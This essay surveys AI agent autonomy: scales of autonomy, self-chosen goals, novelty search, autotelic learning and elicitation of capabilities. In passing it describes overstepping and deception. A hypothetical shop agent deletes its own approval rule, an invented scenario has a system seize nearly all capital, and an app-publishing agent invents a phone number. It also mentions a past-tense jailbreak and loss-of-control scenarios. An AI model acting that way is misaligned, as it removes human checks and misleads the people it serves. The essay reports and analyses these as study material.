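# Letting AI systems set their own goals and actions before their capabilities are understood

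## What it means for an AI system to choose its own goals and actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools such as files, code or the web, with each step depending on the result of the last. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can itself only produce text. Developers surround the model with software called a scaffold, which passes the model's output to the tools, feeds the results back, keeps notes and runs the model again. A system that looks up trains, compares the fares and buys a ticket is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not.

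People who build or use an agent have to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it decides without a human deciding or approving. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and designers set part of it on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, describes how the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and their autonomy increased in parallel. Knowledge of what the underlying models can do has not kept up. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) concluded that even developers often struggle to predict how and why a model acquires new capabilities, and that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

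### Four things a system may decide

A person can let an AI system choose its next action, its intermediate steps or its goal. They can also let it control its own state, meaning its memory, instructions, code or weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model produces). Suppose a small shop takes orders through its own program, and the program charges some customers twice.

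A program's owner tells an AI agent to fix a bug that causes double charges. The goal and the test of success are both clear, but the agent still chooses its actions, such as which file to open, which line to change, and whether to run the tests before or after the edit. If it chooses badly, the owner can usually tell because the double charges continue.

Now the owner asks the agent to improve the program, without saying what counts as an improvement. The agent might speed up the checkout page, write missing tests or replace an old payment library. It has to choose these intermediate steps itself, put them in order and decide when to stop. Most agents today have roughly this much freedom. Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher, observe in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* that humans still specify most end goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans.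 They add that this freedom is hard to do without. A driverless taxi, for example, would be of little use to a rider who had to specify every turn of the wheel.

A system can also adopt sub-goals that the user never mentioned. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a warehouse robot that notices its battery is nearly empty and goes to recharge so that it can continue its deliveries. Staying charged would help with almost any other job too, so it is an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps with many other goals. Acquiring resources and staying in operation are the usual examples.

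If the owner says only "do something useful", the agent has to choose its own goal. It may repair the double charges, or ignore them and draft a newsletter. A self-chosen goal is one that a system forms itself instead of receiving it from a user or developer. The owner now also lacks a standard for judging the work, and can dislike the newsletter but cannot say that the agent failed at its task. Researchers call a learning system autotelic if they have built it to invent, select and practise its own goals. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that ordinary agents still formulate goals largely within particular domains and lack the internal drives that open-ended exploration requires. The public fears systems far more capable than these. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook of AI ethics, describes the most vivid form of this fear as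 a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge radically from those of humankind.

Finally, the owner lets the agent rewrite its own instructions as it sees fit. If the instructions require the agent to ask before it touches payment records, and the agent deletes that line because asking slows the work, every later job runs without that check, even a simple bug fix. Other changes the agent makes to itself also last. A new note in memory changes what the next session starts from, an edit to the scaffold can change which tools and safeguards exist, and a change to the weights changes the model itself. An owner who inspects only the current repair would not see these changes.

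An AI system can choose its own actions without choosing its own goals. Chai and Railton describe how AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found entirely new moves. But it did not choose its goal of winning, which was part of each game.

### Where the choices come from

Every AI system's choices depend on its training and the situation it is placed in. The shop's agent chose to tidy code when told to "do something useful", but other people had set most of its options. Training had already made some responses far more likely than others. The prompt (the text that a model receives as its input) contained the word "useful", and the scaffold supplied a folder of code and no access to the shop's bank account.

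Small changes to these influences can have effects nobody wanted. Chai and Railton cite a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change apparently intended to make the chatbot more agreeable and supportive made its answers sycophantic and less useful.

*What is autonomy, and how does it lead to greater risk from AI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an extreme case among its four invented scenarios. The builders instruct a system to be self-aware and to choose its own goals. It starts with innocuous ones, such as making money and reducing its own failure rate, and ends up controlling almost all capital on earth through a network of intermediaries, without ever departing from its instructions. The essay concludes that whether a system "really" has goals of its own matters only marginally to how dangerous it is. The scenario shows that a goal can originate in a prompt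 even if the person who wrote the prompt never foresaw it, though an invented story can't show how likely such an outcome is. The influence of prompts on goals also complicates experiments, because an agent's choice of goal may reflect the prompt's wording as much as any lasting tendency of the model.

### Two ways of grading autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. Two scales from the same year differ widely.

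*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. The shop example can illustrate these levels too.

| Level | What the model controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | The model drafts a reply to a complaint, and the program displays it |
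| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | The model sorts complaints into refunds and deliveries |
| Tool call | Which prepared function runs, and with what inputs | The model selects the refund function and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and whether to continue | The model looks up orders, issues refunds and repeats until the queue is empty |
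| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | The model writes a script for a case nobody had planned for, and runs it |

In systems up to the level of the multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, so a developer can block the system from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues argue that once the model writes and runs new code, it can open breaches the developer did not foresee, which is partly why they oppose full autonomy.

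Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, focus instead on the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To isolate the effect of that role, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

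A user acting as an operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarizes a report on request and offers completions as the user writes code. A collaborator edits a shared plan with the agent, divides the tasks with it and can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time. A consultant can comment, pause the work and ask for changes but can no longer take over, and the agent asks for advice on which literature to pursue. An approver hears from the agent only when something blocks it or a consequential step needs approval. The agent chooses the datasets itself but asks the approver for a password or for consent to the report's format. An observer gets a finished report, a log of the agent's activity and an emergency off-switch.

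The two scales can rate the same agent very differently. Feng and colleagues' example agent has a tool for executing code at all five of their levels, so an agent that writes and runs its own scripts but must consult its user before each action would rank low on their scale and near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' program-based scale. An agent that has a short, fixed list of functions and runs continuously, with an off-switch as the only human control, would be fully autonomous for Feng and colleagues but only a multi-step agent for Mitchell and colleagues. The program-based scale has also become less clear over time, because coding agents, which routinely write and run new code, are now among the most commercially mature agents. Mitchell and colleagues specify code "beyond predefined constraints", and many coding agents run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a system's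 actions from affecting anything outside it. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous then depends on how well the sandbox contains it.

Neither scale has a level at which the system chooses its own goal. Even the highest level on each begins with a user's request, so "fully autonomous" in this literature does not mean that a system sets its own goals.

### Autonomy and capability

Some scales of AI autonomy rest on the assumption that autonomy grows as systems get better. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy come with progress toward more general AI. The survey also notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

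Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a limited one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this distinction into a procedure for organizations, which rate what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. The first rating informs the second but doesn't determine it.

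Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in practice. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose first giving an agent a task with no help, then adding human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. But a more capable agent will need less help, so the procedure partly measures capability. Even so, developers can always choose to give a capable agent less freedom than it could use.

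The risk an agent poses depends on its capability, which limits how much damage it could do, and its autonomy, which reduces people's chances to notice and intervene. A weak agent without supervision can still compound a small error over many steps. If a strong agent needs approval to act, its safety depends on how closely the approver pays attention, and Feng and colleagues warn that users may stop reading what they approve. They also imagine an agent that cannot earn money alone but can once a user clicks to consent. A safety test that counted only unaided success would rate this agent as safer than a fully independent one, although the two carry similar risks.

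A designer who wants to match a system's freedom to its ability therefore needs to know that ability, which is hard to establish. A capability is something a system can do under some feasible conditions, even if no one has seen it do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Under either definition, a single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show its capabilities through better prompts, more tools, more time or further training. For example, an agent that fails when given three minutes may succeed when given an hour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to record the system's version, its environment and the elicitation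 procedure, because the result may depend substantially on all of them.

A system's affordances are the tools, permissions, money and network access that people give it, and they are distinct from its capabilities and its autonomy. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but have no account to send it from. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any affordances, and few people would worry about it.

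### The dispute

Misalignment means that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to permanent loss of human control over AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organization Apollo Research, compares official definitions of "loss of control" and shows that the term has no settled meaning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any case in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which might already include an agent that cheats on a test. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and four of those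 ended in human extinction.

An agent that acts on its own can test its expectations against the world and learn from the result. Chai and Railton see this ability as the reason agency is both a powerful source of problem-solving and a distinctive source of risk. Supporters of greater freedom hold that a system must be free to choose its goals and actions to discover anything new, and that people cannot find out what it can do while they dictate its every step. Critics hold that granting this freedom before anyone understands the system's capabilities creates a risk of catastrophe that nobody can yet measure. The evidence consists of theoretical arguments, controlled experiments, observations of agents in ordinary use, reports of individual cases in which agents exceeded their limits, and the judgement of experts and the public.

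## The theoretical case for letting systems choose their own goals

Supporters of giving AI systems more freedom start from an argument about search. A program searching for a solution needs to tell promising attempts from poor ones, and the obvious way is to score each attempt by how close it comes to the goal. On hard problems, this score can steer the program away from the solution, because the early steps towards a solution may not resemble it. If so, a developer who fixes a goal in advance and measures every attempt against it also limits what the system can find.

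### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if steps that seem to bring the goal closer actually lead away from it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get free, people must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. Lehman and Stanley built simulated mazes with the same property and compared two ways of searching for a robot that could reach the exit.

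A small neural network steers each robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and four that show roughly where the exit lies. Both searches improve the networks by artificial evolution. Each search tests and scores a population of networks, breeds new ones from the highest scorers with small random changes, and repeats.

In the ordinary version of this search, a robot scores higher the closer it stops to the exit. This rule fails in the harder of the two mazes, where some dead ends stop just short of the exit. A robot that drives into one gets a high score, and its descendants soon make up much of the population. The real route passes through parts of the maze that are farther from the exit than these dead ends, so a robot that has mastered only the first stretch scores lower and tends to leave no descendants.

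Novelty search keeps everything else the same but scores robots for doing something new:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it stops.
2. Compare that place with the stopping places of the other current robots and of an archive of earlier ones, and find the *k* nearest.
3. Take the average distance to those neighbours as the robot's score.
4. If the score is above a set threshold, add the robot to the archive.
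5. Breed the next robots from the highest scorers, and stop once a robot reaches the exit.

The formula for the score is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where x is the robot's stopping place, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist measures how far apart two places are. Suppose k is three. A robot whose neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, while a robot alone in an unexplored corridor, with neighbours 10, 12 and 14 units away, scores 12. Once a dead end has filled up, stopping there earns almost nothing. The archive keeps the search from drifting back to places it has already covered.

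In the easier maze, both methods found the exit in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the closeness search in three. Breeding from robots picked at random succeeded in four, so rewarding closeness worked no better there than random selection. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar gap in other mazes. In the most deceptive one, the closeness search never found the exit in 100 runs, while novelty search found it in 48 and a variant that rewards unexpected outcomes found it in 67.

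These counts are strong evidence that a reasonable-looking score can keep a search from finding the solution, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed the mazes to be deceptive. Lehman and Stanley argue that deception becomes more likely as goals become more ambitious, and they support this with a second test on a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. An ordinary score favours whichever robot falls farthest forward, which is a poor start for walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the only new behaviour left is staying upright for a step. The robots it produced walked significantly farther than those selected by the ordinary score.

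But none of these robots chose a goal. The researchers replaced one score with another, and they still used the exit to decide when to stop. The experiments support dropping closeness to the exit as a guide to each step, which is a narrower claim than that a system should choose its own goals.

### Agents that set themselves goals

Autotelic agents choose their own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys attempts to build them with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Children's play inspired the idea. Children invent their own problems and judge for themselves when they have solved one, and in the process they acquire skills that turn out to be useful later.

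In this framework a goal is written g = (z, R). Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it, for instance by returning 1 if the cylinder is in the drawer and 0 if it is not. Developers give an ordinary learning system its R, whereas a fully autotelic system has to learn both z and R.

The agent then repeats a loop. It observes its surroundings, say a table with a cylinder and a drawer, and generates possible goals from the descriptions it can represent. It selects one and practises it for a limited time using a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on the current situation and the goal. It judges the attempt with its own function R, then updates the policy, its descriptions of goals, R and its rule for selecting the next goal. It can also learn from failures by relabelling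 them with the goals they happened to achieve. If it tries to put the cylinder in the drawer and the cylinder ends up on the floor, it can use the attempt as an example of how to put the cylinder on the floor.

The agent still needs a way to select a goal, since most goals in a rich environment are either trivial or out of reach. One rule is to follow learning progress, the change in the agent's own success rate. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, estimate it as

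learning progress = | current success rate − earlier success rate |

and let the agent practise each goal in proportion to the result. The table applies the rule to three invented goals for a robot.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup (mastered) | 96% | 98% | 2 points | 10% |
| Open a drawer (learnable) | 20% | 38% | 18 points | 90% |
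| Lift the house (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The robot spends most of its time on the drawer, where it is improving with practice. When its success there levels off, its progress falls to zero and it moves on to another goal. The vertical bars mean that a decline counts as much as an improvement, so if the robot begins to drop cups, it goes back to practising with them. The agent also picks some goals at random, because a goal it never tries will never show progress. Gaven and colleagues start by choosing every goal at random, then reduce the random share to a fifth. At that point the robot would still try to lift the house in about one of every fifteen attempts.

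A simpler rule would be to practise goals of medium difficulty, but it fails when success depends on luck. An agent that tries to predict coin tosses is right half the time however long it practises, so this rule would keep it practising indefinitely. A rule based on learning progress would give the task low priority, because the agent's progress would be near zero.

Gaven and colleagues tested their method in a small text-based world with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. After 500,000 attempts, an agent built on a small language model had reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of achievable goal, while agents that chose goals at random or used a cruder estimate of progress had not. A version in which experts had grouped the goals beforehand learned faster, largely because it could set aside all the impossible goals together.

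The agent in this test decided what to practise next, but the researchers had defined every goal it could choose from. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that this is typical. In most of the systems they survey, engineers define the space of goals and the rewards, and even agents that learn their own descriptions usually draw goals from situations similar to those they have already met. One exception, IMAGINE, recombines the words of known goals into new ones. The survey also counts any agent that selects its own goals as autotelic, including a game-playing program that only adjusts the balance between two kinds of reward. Much of the evidence for autotelic learning therefore comes from agents that choose among goals people have defined for them.

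### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) looks at what a system produces instead of how it picks its goals. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of artifacts it produces both novel and learnable. Artifacts may be aircraft designs, theorems or strategies for a game. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the first t, and let E denote the average over random outcomes.

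The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stops studying at any point, the system will always go on to produce something harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that studying more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

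An engineering student who has studied the first 20 aircraft designs from such a system would find design 50 puzzling and some later design even more puzzling, which makes the designs novel to her. If she studied designs 21 to 40 first, design 50 would puzzle her less, which makes the designs learnable. Hughes and colleagues point out that both properties depend on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

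A system can meet either the novelty condition or the learnability condition without meeting the other. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the viewer understands that every pattern is equally likely, nothing on the screen is new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the viewer always sees something new but can't use earlier channels to predict the next.

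AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, meets both conditions for human observers. During training it kept finding strategies that experts would not have expected, and people who studied its games improved their results against it. AdA, an agent trained on up to 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, meets them only for a while, because the flow of new skills began to level off after about a month of training. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text does not meet them for any observer who can model that text, because the observer would eventually have nothing left to learn.

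From this definition, Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI, meaning one that performs a wide range of tasks better than any person can, must be open-ended. People extend their knowledge by inventing things without a fixed end point, and a system that generally surpasses them would have to be able to do the same. Its discoveries would have to be new to people, and the system would be useful only if people could learn from them. They add that a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach this ability, because people seldom fully record how ideas develop and because producing something new requires continually adjusting to what already exists. They expect the fastest route to resemble the scientific method, with the system forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results.

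The claim about data is easier to accept than the claim about superhuman AI. A system that outperformed people at every task they know of and then stopped improving would be superhuman without being endlessly novel. The definition of open-endedness also doesn't require a system to choose its own goals. AlphaGo meets the definition although, like AlphaZero, it did not choose its goal of winning. So even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, it may not have to choose its own goals, and Hughes and colleagues treat agents that do so as one route among several. Their novelty condition also requires a system to remain partly unpredictable, which has consequences for safety.

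### Learning from the system's own experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading figures in reinforcement learning, make a related case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science. They add that more human data would not be enough anyway, because it does not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. A system has to learn these by acting and observing what happens.

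"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, as its main example. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with software that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton think human judgement can hold a system back as much as human data can. If an expert scores cake recipes only by reading them, the system can never learn that a strange-looking recipe tastes good, but it can learn this if people eat the cake and report how they liked it. Silver and Sutton call such a signal a grounded reward, because it measures the consequences of an action. Other examples are exam results, heart rate and the strength of a new material. They want agents to collect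 these signals over months or years and adapt as they go, instead of starting afresh with every conversation. Such agents might also develop ways of reasoning unlike human thought. They suggest that a system trained only on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newton's terms, which scientists got beyond by making hypotheses and running experiments.

But the user still sets the goal in this proposal. Someone might ask an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the reward proved to be a poor measure, the user's feedback would adjust it. The agent would have great freedom over its actions, strategies and eventually its way of thinking in pursuing the user's goal. AlphaProof had even less freedom to set its own goals, since people supplied the problems and software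 judged the answers.

Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also think their approach offers some protection. An agent that learns continuously could notice when its behaviour distresses people and change it, and real-world experiments such as drug trials take time, which would slow any self-improvement. They do not guarantee that the corrections would be enough.

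### Who decides what is interesting

A search for novelty can easily fill up with worthless novelties. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from their hard maze, which let robots wander into empty space and always stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then found the exit in only five of 100 runs, not significantly better than the two of 100 for a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

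Learning progress has a similar weakness. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which the inventors of novelty search co-wrote, describes an agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but nobody would want it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any hand-written formula can exclude such tasks, because a system rewarded for a measure of novelty will find easy ways to score well on it.

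Their remedy is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. They tested it in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 dull variations such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. The program weighted tasks by the agent's learning progress, but cut a task's weight to a thousandth whenever the language model judged it boring. These agents outperformed agents that used learning progress alone or chose tasks at random. Human taste still entered the experiment through the text that trained the language model and through the researchers' own list of 15 tasks worth learning.

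The other proposals also depend on somebody's standard. Novelty search needs a definition of what counts as different behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley say that designers must fit it to the problem. In the maze, they compared robots by where they stopped. When they instead compared only each robot's final distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical, successes in the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. In the formal definition of open-endedness, the observer's measure of error determines which features of an artifact matter, and Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. Colas and colleagues accept that people will ultimately have to judge autotelic agents by whether they find the agents' behaviour interesting.

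A designer who gives up a fixed goal therefore tends to bring in another through the choice of what to measure, and this goal is harder to notice because nobody has written it down. It can still leave the system far more freedom than an explicit target would. The novelty score in the maze contained no information about where the exit was. Even when the researchers divided the maze into only 16 squares and counted all robots in the same square as identical, novelty search remained far more successful than the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. Supporters can reasonably reply that a system can make real discoveries under a loose standard of what is interesting, although that standard still comes from people.

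### What recent mathematics suggests

Mathematics is a hard test for the claim that fixed goals limit discovery, because AI systems have recently achieved a great deal there with goals that people gave them. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Claude, working largely on its own, took eleven days to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had stated both problems long before. Gangloff finds that this is also true of this year's other AI contributions to mathematics, and writes that models do not yet explore without a fixed objective, as mathematicians do when they decide which questions to ask and which definitions to introduce.

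These results count against any broad claim that a system must choose its own goals to find something new. They are still consistent with the maze experiments, where the method that failed was rewarding every step for its closeness to the target. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects a finished proof and gives no credit for an attempt that only resembles one. Posing new questions can also change what a field studies, and these results don't show what AI systems would discover if they posed their own.

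A system that posed its own questions would face, on a much larger scale, the problem of deciding which ones are interesting. Software can already generate conjectures faster than anyone can read them, so the hard part is choosing among them. Gangloff used Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, to investigate whether a program can learn from mathematicians how to choose. He looked at three signs that people value a theorem: contributors list it among a file's main results, it appears in a curated collection, or it has a name.

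A simple statistical model, given measurable features of each theorem and its proof, ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield in 78% to 83% of comparisons. It tended to rank theorems higher if they had short statements and deep proofs that draw on several areas. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the ranking, so the model can rank a result as soon as someone has proved it. A language model given the proofs did about as well, and better on the curated collections, because it had information about which results mathematicians teach and celebrate.

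The three groups also largely agreed. A single set of weights preserved between 91% and 99% of the model's advantage over chance for each group. A system could therefore learn a whole community's standard for what is interesting, rather than one designer's. But all the training examples are choices mathematicians have already made. A system guided by them could select its own theorems, but it would have little basis for recognizing a theorem whose importance mathematicians did not yet recognize.

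## The argument that capabilities show only when a system is free to act

Supporters of greater freedom also argue that people need it to find out what an AI system can do. A developer with no interest in new theorems or game strategies still has to know whether an agent could break into a bank's computers, and an agent that only ever follows narrow instructions may never show it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

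1. A test gives only a lower bound on a system's capability.
2. Tests with set tasks and few tools miss some of what the system could do.
3. Decisions about safety depend on what the system could do, including things nobody has seen it do.
4. Therefore people must give the system freedom to act and observe the result.

The conclusion follows only if no safer method would reveal the same capabilities. It also does not specify what kind of freedom the system should have, and supporters' different reasons for a trial require different kinds.

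### Discovery, measurement and gradual deployment

In the discovery version of the argument, a free system may reveal abilities that nobody thought to test, since evaluators can write tests only for what they can imagine. Bengio and colleagues give the example of researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more benign surprise, in which an agent publishing an iPhone app changed how it worked to use less computing, without being asked. The discovery version calls for the most freedom, because a system restricted to a list of tasks has little chance to show an ability missing from the list.

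In the measurement version of the argument, evaluators already worry about an ability, such as hacking. They expect a system to show that ability fully only if it has the tools and time a real attacker would have. They choose the goal but leave the system free to decide how to reach it.

Supporters of gradual deployment want society to learn from using a system while its capabilities are still modest. Some harms appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which further training to sound warm made language models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard tests. Early use also gives institutions time to prepare, but it puts part of the risk on users and bystanders, who may not know they are taking part in a trial.

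### How far results move with better elicitation

The measurement version of the argument has the most direct evidence, because evaluators can test the same model under tight and generous conditions and compare the results. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in an ordinary test and what it would show with better elicitation.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the gap in a common unit, based on how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with C′ performs without it, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools,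 beat the much larger GPT-3 at factual questions and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20. One agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a coding test, though it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above five, and adapting a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models they studied are long out of date, but newer ones still show a gap.

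In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each model could also submit up to 999 answers in a run, and software summarized its earlier work when the record grew too long. The table shows the average effect of the larger budgets on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring.

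| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tried | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
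| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gap was wide on two benchmarks and almost zero on the other three. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, so there was little left to gain. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but using 600 times as many tokens still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is less precise than it looks because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems. The gain amounts to fewer than two problems and varied widely between models.

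Extra attempts raised scores on every benchmark by 6 to 17 points. In half the runs, the evaluators told the model after each attempt whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The evaluators also counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, which overstates how useful the model would be to someone who could not tell the right answer from the wrong ones. In hacking, though, an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, so a test that allows many attempts is more realistic.

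The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a larger effect in its own hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' estimated horizon from about two hours to about 14. One simulated company network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and none of the models tested could complete the task with fewer than 30 million tokens.

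AISI explains that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI still kept its 2.5-million-token limit for some published comparisons. It explained in May 2026 that models succeeded so often without the limit that their time horizons could no longer be calculated.

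Recent evidence on scaffolds is more limited. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, which tests AI agents, that changing the elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than changing the model version.

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a telephone number for the review form. The trial cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A coding benchmark would have tested the development but missed the forms, the waiting and the invented number.

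These results support the second premise under some conditions. Tight budgets and missing tools can hide a good deal of capability, especially in long tasks where an agent can check its own work, but such limits hide very little when evaluators already allow plenty of time or when more effort doesn't help.

### What the premises leave out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success in a test establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. For example, a system that finds a certain kind of security flaw has shown that it can find flaws of that kind. But the bound applies to the task the system performed and may not extend to the broader skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers often train models on tasks very similar to those in benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training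 data. A high score can then overstate how well the model would do elsewhere.

The first premise also applies to free trials. If an agent with internet access does nothing alarming for a week, the evaluators have learned only what it did that week. It may have lacked a reason or enough time to do anything else. A free trial can raise the lower bound on a system's capabilities, but it can't establish the upper bound that a developer needs to call the system safe.

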